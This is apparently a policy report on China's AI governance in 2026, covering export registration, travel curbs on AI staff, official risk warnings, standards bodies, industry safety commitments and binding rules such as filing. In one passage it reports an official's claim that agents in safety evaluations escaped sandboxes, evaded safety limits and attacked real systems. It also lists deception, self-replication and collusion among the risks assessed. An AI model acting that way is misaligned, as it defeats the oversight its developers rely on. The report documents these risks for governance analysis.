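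Part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, and they must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The duty covers transferring ownership, licensing the technology for use abroad and letting a foreign party become its owner or controller, including in deals already under way. On this wording, a company planning a sale like that of Manus would probably have to register the sale if its technology was listed. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until a final catalogue takes effect.

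DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax were among the first to register. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said they had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The two companies finished within six days, which suggests that registration need not be a serious obstacle, though state media had an obvious reason to publicise a quick success.

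Z.ai had attended the July meetings, yet it publicly released the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). What officials said in the summer evidently did not amount to a general ban on open releases.

The October announcement did not include the other two proposals from July. It did not create a national security offence for leaking or stealing AI technology. The registration duty does not settle who may fund a start-up, because it covers foreign takeovers but apparently not ordinary minority investments.

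### Travel restrictions on AI staff

Officials have also tried to keep the people who build the models from taking their knowledge abroad. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. *Ever-Wider Controls on AI and Chip Talent* (Wu, 2026) notes that China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. The older limits did not cover many of the country's best AI specialists, because they work for private technology companies.

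On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials had recently begun explaining the wider restrictions to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives needed approval to travel. Sources also said the government planned to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

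The travel restrictions are not a general ban on leaving China, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list. Huang (2026) writes in *Beijing Expands Exit Restrictions on Technology Talent* that the aim is to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. The restrictions therefore clearly reflect concern about technology leakage. None of the accounts connects them with the risk that a model might cause harm.

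The legal basis for the travel restrictions on AI staff is uncertain. The State Council published new exit and entry rules in July 2026, which took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes exit bans on people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security. Wu treats the rules as a legal basis for tightening the restrictions on AI staff. But according to Huang, the relevant clause covers citizens who break rules such as export controls, if their conduct could endanger that security. This does not obviously cover an engineer who has broken no rule, let alone the engineer's spouse. The travel approvals also began months before the rules took effect.

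The approvals therefore look like informal instructions, though they are harder to ignore than most because the state controls the border. The October export controls could strengthen them. An executive who let restricted technology leave China without the required registration or licence might break technology export rules, and could then face an exit ban if officials saw a security danger.

The policy could also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who left would escape the restrictions, and China would lose their later work.

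### How reliable are the anonymous accounts?

Many news outlets repeated the stories about the July meetings and the travel restrictions, but this adds little confirmation. Articles about the meetings in Singapore and elsewhere trace back to one Reuters report, and the Taiwanese and Ukrainian articles about travel restrictions on families summarise Bloomberg's reporting.

All three sources in the Reuters report described meetings about restricting foreign access, and the October draft later made that claim more credible. The claims about a national security offence and start-up funding come from one person, and no published measure has confirmed them. Reuters acknowledged that officials were still discussing the scope of the restrictions and might never introduce them, so the lack of a published measure does not show that the source was wrong.

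Reuters did not say whether its sources worked for the government or for companies, which makes their motives hard to judge. A company employee might publicize a proposal to build opposition to it, while an official might leak it to test the reaction. Either could describe a meeting accurately but leave out details that did not suit their purpose. The commerce ministry, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

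Bloomberg's travel reports have several sources, including two for the notices about families, and describe a practice that many people must have experienced directly. The State Council's rules make the reports more plausible because they show that the government wants to prevent people from taking technology abroad. But the rules do not confirm that agencies keep a list of AI staff or require approval for relatives. The April and May dispute over US investment is also a reason to be cautious about the exact wording of any reported instruction.

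Leaks probably also skew the picture of what officials discuss. Export limits, investment and travel affect share prices and careers, so people have reasons to talk about them and financial journalists have reasons to ask. A technical meeting about how to test a model for hacking ability would be less likely to reach the news. The published record is therefore evidence that officials discussed technology leakage, but not of how much time they spent on it.

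### Public warnings from the CAC and the spy chief

Officials can influence developers without meeting them, by saying publicly which risks they are worried about. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity week. Jiemian's *Cyberspace Administration: AI Faces Five Main Security Risks* (2026) reports the list in detail.

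Wang began with weaknesses inherent in the technology, such as reasoning that people cannot easily check and errors caused by small changes in input. These make AI hard to use where mistakes are dangerous. Wang then described a leap in models' abilities. Some frontier models had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, which made attacks easier and defence harder. Wang also said that several technology giants had recently disclosed cases in which models escaped control during safety evaluations. Agents had escaped sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), evaded safety limits and attacked real systems outside. Wang did not name the companies, but said that great vigilance was needed against the risk of "extreme loss of control".

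The CAC was also worried about agents with broad access to a user's computer, such as OpenClaw, which became popular early in 2026. An attacker who took over such an agent could use it to steal data or enter a network. Wang then discussed misuse, which included spreading false information, dangerous research in biology and genetics, and the decline in demand for traditional labour. Finally, Wang raised "technological hegemony", accusing some countries of using export controls to block supply chains and of publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' models.

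About two weeks later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six risks Chen listed. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply and in large quantities. He also covered cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, US technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI.

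Chen cited two US models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack capability. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations. Reuters' unnamed sources had said that Mythos worried the authorities, and these remarks from a named minister support that claim.

Chen also warned that Chinese users were causing serious leaks by entering sensitive information into foreign AI products, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight. The existing rules apply mainly to services open to the public, so a law on research and development could apply to models before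 their launch. Chen did not say which models the new reviews should cover or what would count as failing a review.

Wang spoke explicitly about loss of control, which is not in either Martin's or China Daily's summary of Chen's six risks. Chen gave more attention to espionage and political stability, as an intelligence chief might. Both treated hacking by advanced models as a serious danger and criticised foreign technology controls. A developer could conclude from these remarks that the authorities would take a cyber incident seriously, but would learn little about what to do before releasing a model.

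The warnings also did not mean Beijing wanted to slow AI development. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls innovation the main driving force and security the baseline requirement, another version of the development-and-security formula. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown at about the same time. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP for *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that China feared others might use "security" to restrict its technological development.

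The same AFP report gives some reasons for the change in emphasis. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said that Chinese policy focuses more on present harms to people and society. He believes that recent jumps in capability, high-profile incidents and the automation of AI development have made AI a higher priority for the government. Kevin Xu, a technology investor in the United States, expected cyber risks from agents acting without human oversight to rank very high among Beijing's concerns. Chinese officials also had an example involving a Chinese app. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

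Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg described officials privately asking a developer to test a model for hacking ability before release or to report a loss of control. Officials may have made such requests through less visible channels, such as the CAC's filing process or the cyber testing in which the Ministry of State Security takes part. They also have a new reason to ask developers about incidents. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. Chinese officials can use that channel to report an accident at a Chinese company only if they know about it.

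## Which bodies turn official expectations into industry practice?

A developer can learn from public warnings like Wang's and Chen's what worries the authorities, but not which tests to run or when to hold a model back. Several organisations between the ministries and the companies work out these details by writing standards, collecting signed promises, testing models and drafting model policies. None of them can fine a company or stop a release, so their influence depends on the agencies behind them and on the chance that a regulator will later make their texts compulsory.

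| Body | Who stands behind it | Who takes part | What it can ask of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, a standards committee | The CAC | State institutes, laboratories and companies | To follow standards, which bind only if a law or regulator relies on them |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | MIIT, through its think tank | AI companies | To keep the promises it has signed |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | The government, though the responsible agency is unclear | Universities, laboratories and state think tanks | Voluntary cooperation |
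| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A state-backed laboratory and a private consultancy | Their own researchers | Voluntary use of their risk thresholds and tests |

### TC260 and the Governance Framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It formally belongs to the national standards administration, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC. Companies help write its documents. For example, the drafters of a guide to the secure use of AI, released for comment in January 2026, came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), two state-owned banks and the technical institutes of several ministries. Taking part lets companies learn early what officials expect and argue for requirements they can meet.

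TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and adds broader policy measures. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from the European standards project SESEC, version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

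To prevent loss of control, version 2.0 recommends human control at critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Neither would work on copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

TC260 warned that terrorists and extremist groups could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It told developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of their training data. This is one of its more concrete recommendations, because an inspector could in principle check the data. TC260 also wrote that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it recommended only that developers better assess how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

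The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn its ideas into binding standards faster than the US government would. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, which covered labelling AI-made content, were in force by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

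However, labelling may be an unusually easy case. An inspector can see whether a video carries a label, but finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires specialised tests. Sheehan and Singer say the science behind such tests is immature, in China and elsewhere.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) instead credited the Chinese government with issuing the framework. Guidance from a standards committee creates no legal duties, even when state media present it as government policy.

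TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes in its preface a jump in automated, large-scale cyberattacks and notes that attacks can increasingly cause harm in the physical world. It also discusses AI that improves itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology could develop faster than people can foresee or control. One of its five governing principles has "preventing loss of control" in its title. A new appendix of about nine pages covers managing risks from agents, and another part proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Yet the framework still calls innovation and development the first priority.

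Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, argues that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing to issue new binding rules. This is an inference about the CAC's motives, but the format suits that purpose, since TC260 was able to add the appendix on agents within months of OpenClaw's rise without requiring any developer to change a product.

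### The Alliance and its safety commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance gives the industry ministry (MIIT) a similar channel to companies. MIIT guides the alliance, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs its secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI arm. The large-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The other signatories were SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360. Moonshot AI and StepFun were not on the list.

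The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. Signatories agree to put someone in charge of safety and set up a specialist team. They agree to test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promise to protect training and user data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and carry out safety research.

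The wording lets companies set their own "realistic safety risk baselines" and decide which safeguards are appropriate for open-source releases. The promise on testing emphasises reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but does not mention hacking or weapons. The text's closest reference to loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI that operates physical machines.

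The alliance's text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that some of the language is identical, but that the Chinese commitments differ in one major way, which is that they contain no red lines. The Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached them, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy the model at all. Singer suggests that the Chinese commitments may omit such promises because the government did not want to appear to be overregulating AI.

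Written red lines have not made the Seoul promises more effective in China. Zhipu signed the promises in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI followed in early 2025. All three were supposed to publish safety frameworks, but none had by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Five of the other Seoul signatories had not published one either.

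The alliance's promises could still matter because some of its earlier work led to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led alliance working groups that made recommendations and drafted a joint self-discipline pledge. Singer traces the later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. Signatories therefore have reason to treat the commitments as a possible draft of future law. But the earlier rules largely addressed content, a long-standing concern of the CAC, so promises about frontier risk may not become law as readily.

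### The 2025 revision and its signatories

CAICT led a revision of the commitments, which it presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven promises, including a new one on international cooperation. The revised text is clearer about misuse. In its sixth promise, companies commit to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. But the revision dropped the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements in agents, which was the only explicit mention of a problem related to loss of control.

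Accounts differ on who accepted the revision. Zhang and colleagues report that five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed the new version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek and other important companies as conspicuously absent from the second round. CAICT's announcement mentions signatory companies but does not name them. DeepSeek may have objected to the new text, or simply seen no need to sign again.

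CAICT said it would follow up through disclosure, testing and verification. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large companies reportedly described how they had carried out the commitments they signed in December 2024. Such disclosures let outsiders compare a company's promises with its own account of its practices, but they are not independent audits. Neither version of the commitments includes a penalty for breaking them.

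The alliance has since turned to agents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the alliance led a set of agent safety commitments that 13 companies signed, before the OpenClaw agent became popular. In March 2026 it advised organisations using OpenClaw to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

MIIT's vulnerability database and the national computer emergency centre issued warnings about the same problem, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw. Concordia AI reports that the alliance concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. A few cloud companies can add safeguards for many customers at once, which is easier than persuading every user to read a guide. Officials went further where they had direct authority, restricting OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government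 agencies.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CAICT presented the revised commitments at a session hosted by a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese AI experts launched the association in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, described it as China's equivalent of other governments' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how the association came about.

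The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at its centre, and its listed address and telephone number are there. Its experts include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Both have warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.

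Fu said the association had government support, but it is unclear which agency provided it. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the NDRC. Huo Fupeng, the head of an NDRC innovation centre, later spoke at the association's July 2025 session. This fits their suggestion but is weak evidence, since officials often speak at events their agencies don't run.

The comparison with foreign safety institutes is partly misleading, because the UK and US institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association did so. The UK institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, while the association appeared to have no budget or dedicated staff. Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but the association doesn't direct their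 work. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main function is to represent China in international discussions.

The association's launch statement differs for foreign and Chinese audiences. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both call for scientific consensus on red lines.

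The association has nevertheless made frontier risk more prominent in Chinese discussions. Its July 2025 session was the first plenary at the World AI Conference to focus on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the head of a major state-affiliated think tank used it to warn about weapons misuse. The association was still active the following summer, although Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that a planned world AI organisation would replace it as China's main international vehicle. In July 2026, the association organised an event in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Experts can reach a common view at such meetings, but developers don't have to follow it.

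### Red lines from Shanghai

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. It proposes the thresholds that the Chinese commitments lacked. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

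Analysts decide where a model stands by considering the environment in which people will use it, the source of the threat and the ability that would make the harm possible. One red line in biology, for example, is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The framework links this red line to tests of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and its skill at laboratory research. Developers should predict a model's abilities before training it, test them before release and keep monitoring afterwards.

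Shanghai AI Laboratory then applied the method itself in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which examined seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in an updated report, version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026. The laboratory's summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists five areas and adds ways to reduce the risks in each. Biological and chemical risks are not among the five, although TC260 had singled them out five months earlier.

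Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tracks models over time. It initially covered 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform measures risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Since Concordia AI designed the indices, they are more useful for comparing models than for directly measuring the chance of disaster.

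This work gives Chinese developers ready-made tests in their own language, but few have published comparable results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. Some of the others may test privately, but a regulator would need to see their unpublished results to find out.

### AI in emergency planning

Emergency planning could give regulators a reason to ask for those results. In February 2025, the Party leadership and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security incidents as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. In April, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. He repeated the call in his July 2026 speech, which MIRI,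 a US institute that studies extreme AI risks, excerpts in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues infer from the plan that officials are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The plan's list alone does not establish this, because it also includes data security incidents, which rarely cause deaths. TC260's warnings about weapons and loss of control strengthen the inference.

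TC260 turned the general idea into an emergency response guide for providers of generative AI, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Its recommendations include automated monitoring of users' prompts and models' outputs. But the guide refers only briefly to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, so a provider could follow it and still have no plan for losing control of a model.

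To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose, in a paper first released in November 2025, that frontier developers adopt frontier safety policies. In these policies, a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific dangerous ability. Writing down the thresholds and safeguards would be part of the prevention phase, and regularly testing whether a model is approaching a threshold would be part of the monitoring phase.

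The researchers suggest that regulators require developers, as part of filing, to maintain a frontier safety policy and pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps using Shanghai AI Laboratory's suite. At a minimum, the policy would name several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities and the safeguards for each. Legislators could also write the duty into a future AI law. The researchers recommend channels for reporting incidents to the authorities, information sharing between companies and regular emergency exercises.

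Zhang and colleagues' proposal builds on a familiar procedure and would make companies' safety policies harder to abandon. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat that decision as a reason to write such duties into law.

The proposal comes from researchers at Chinese, British and American universities and is weak evidence of what officials intend to do. The researchers acknowledge that its policies work best for risks that people can foresee and measure. Companies that assess themselves may under-report problems, and government tests may become too rigid. A duty attached to filing might also not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

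### Testing for cyber misuse

Officials have been especially clear about their concern that models could help attackers, but that concern has not led to a legal duty to test for the risk. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI. The Governance Framework covers AI-enabled attacks but is not legally binding.

TC260 came closer to a specific requirement in February 2024. In draft security requirements for generative AI, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that write malware or copy themselves. The final standard of April 2025, which regulators use in filing, covers 31 other kinds of risk. It does not require tests for dangerous abilities, so a company could meet it without checking how well its model can hack.

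The industry commitments only partly fill the gap. Under the 2024 text, companies must red-team their models but need not test whether the models can carry out attacks. The 2025 promise to assess abuse "in frontier fields" could include cyberattacks, but each company can decide what the phrase means and how to test for such abuse.

CAICT has carried out such tests itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes its evaluation of coding models, along with a 58-page safety report it published in November 2025. In the evaluation, CAICT tested 15 models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. This is a more useful measure than a general hacking score because it shows how much a model helps someone who could not otherwise mount an attack. As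 a think tank, CAICT can publish a poor result or pass it to MIIT, but it cannot order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

Company responses vary. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyber offence but has not published the results. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI had curbed the cyber offence abilities of its Kimi model. Moonshot was not among the first 17 signatories of the alliance's December 2024 promises, so those promises do not explain its decision. It may have been responding to official warnings, preparing for export controls on AI that writes malicious code, or trying to reassure customers.

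## What do the binding rules require, and what do they leave out?

A company faces no penalty for breaking an industry commitment, but it can be made to stop offering its service if it breaks a binding AI rule. Since 2022, Chinese agencies have written separate rules for different kinds of products, and nearly all of them apply only when a company offers a product to the public. Most are regulations that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with other agencies. These regulations rank below the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and often rely on those laws for penalties.

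| Rule | In force since | Main duties for companies | Penalties in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | 1 March 2022 | File influential algorithms, let users turn off personalised recommendations | Warning and correction order, then suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 renminbi |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | File algorithms, label synthetic content, verify users' identities | None of its own; other laws apply |
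| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Control content and training data, assess security, file the service | Warning and correction order, then suspension |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-made content | None of its own; other laws apply |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | None | None |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | Spring 2026 | Set up an ethics committee and review risky research | None of its own; other laws apply |
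| Human-like companion measures | 15 July 2026 | Limit dependency, protect minors, assess safety | Warning and correction order, then shutdown and fines of up to 200,000 renminbi |

New rules add to existing ones. A company that runs an AI companion must follow both the companion measures and the earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

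### Algorithms, deepfakes and labels

The 2022 provisions cover algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops, as well as algorithms that dispatch work, such as assigning orders to couriers. *Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, identifies the main duties. Companies may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to charge unreasonably different prices. They must explain the basic logic of their recommendations and offer a mode for minors that limits content and usage time.

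These provisions also created the algorithm filing system. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that it could shape what many people think or lead them to act together. Before the AI rules, a 2018 CAC regulation had already applied this phrase to services such as forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming. It is now the usual test for whether an AI service must file, which shows how closely the system follows the CAC's earlier supervision of online speech.

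"Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or alters text, speech, music, images and virtual characters. The 2023 provisions apply to the companies that offer such services and to "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind them. Both must file their algorithms if the service meets the public opinion test.

The labelling measures made an existing duty more precise. A provider must mark AI-made content with a label that people can see or hear, and add a second label to the file's metadata to identify the content's origin. Platforms that distribute content must check for the metadata and warn users when a file appears to be synthetic. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it, but must first tell the user that they are responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. The ByteDance case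 of April 2026 concerned such labels.

### The generative AI measures and their scope

The generative AI measures date from July 2023. Official questions and answers about the measures list the problems that prompted them: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias. Article 4 is well known for its content duties, but it also requires companies to take effective steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, and build and optimise models. A company therefore has some duties about how it makes a model, but only if it offers the model to the public.

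Under Article 2, the measures do not apply to companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but have "not provided generative AI services to the public within the territory". The exemption depends on who receives the service, not on a company's size, the computing power behind a model or what the model can do.

The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Han Kun's *Balance and Development* (2023) explains that the agencies added it after public comments, and that it greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model. It also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally. The agencies also softened the penalties. PwC's briefing on the final measures (2023) notes that they removed the draft's fines and the power to end a provider's use of generative AI.

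### Companions, avatars and ethics review

The measures on AI companions brought back fines. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, and five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. They exclude customer service, general question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

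Officials were worried about users, especially young ones, becoming dependent on AI companions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 percent said they "only wanted to chat with AI". Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like companion. When a user shows signs of dependency, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

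A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has submitted its assessment before they list the app. Latham & Watkins reports fines of 10,000 to 100,000 renminbi for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. These sums are trivial for a large company, so the main threat is an order to shut down the service. Article 29 also lets the agencies summon a provider's managers to a talk after an incident or when the service poses a significant safety risk, so officials can combine talks with formal measures under the same rules.

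Binding rules may soon cover digital avatars. The CAC's draft measures on "digital virtual humans" would require security assessments, algorithm filing and stronger data protection, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026). The consultation ended on 6 May 2026. Like the earlier rules, the draft covers services for the public in China.

Unlike all of these, the ethics review measures apply to research and development. Sources date them to 20 March, 2 April or 3 April 2026, probably because the agencies signed them before publishing them. They cover AI work in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee with experts in technology, ethics and law. The project leader applies to the committee with a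 description of the algorithm, the data sources, the testing methods and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must usually recheck an approved project at least once a year.

The company must also ask the authorities to organise a second review by outside experts for three kinds of development work. These are human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

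Geopolitechs compares the procedure to an administrative approval and to the supervision of medicines. The comparison fits the second review better than the first. In an ordinary case, the company's own committee decides. The company may hire an outside service centre only if it has no suitable committee. The measures require companies to let the committee work independently, but its members may still find it hard to stop a project that their employer considers important.

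### How a chatbot gets through filing

A Chinese company that has trained a general-purpose chatbot must complete the procedure before opening it to the public, because the chatbot could influence public opinion. Offering the model only through an API would not avoid this requirement, since the national standard counts programmable interfaces as a way of providing a service.

The company usually has to make two filings. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it files algorithms with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. If the chatbot also includes a search engine and a ranking system, those need their own algorithm filings. Together, the filings disclose the company's technical documentation, risk management, data protection, human oversight, content moderation, and assessments of accuracy and cybersecurity. The CAC tends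 to be more cautious about products that depend on foreign software services or infrastructure, which Chinese authorities cannot easily control.

The security assessment is the hardest part to prepare. Services are assessed against the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 (translated by CSET in *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The standard is recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, so it does not bind companies by itself. But it exists to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its service was safe. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which make the kind of products it covers.

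**Training data.** Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open-source dataset, the company checks a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check on the data it has collected, then filters all the data before training.

An assessor later tests the filtered data. For each type, such as text or images, people inspect at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean. The assessor also looks for evidence that the company respected copyright, obtained consent for personal information, and did not collect data from websites that forbid it.

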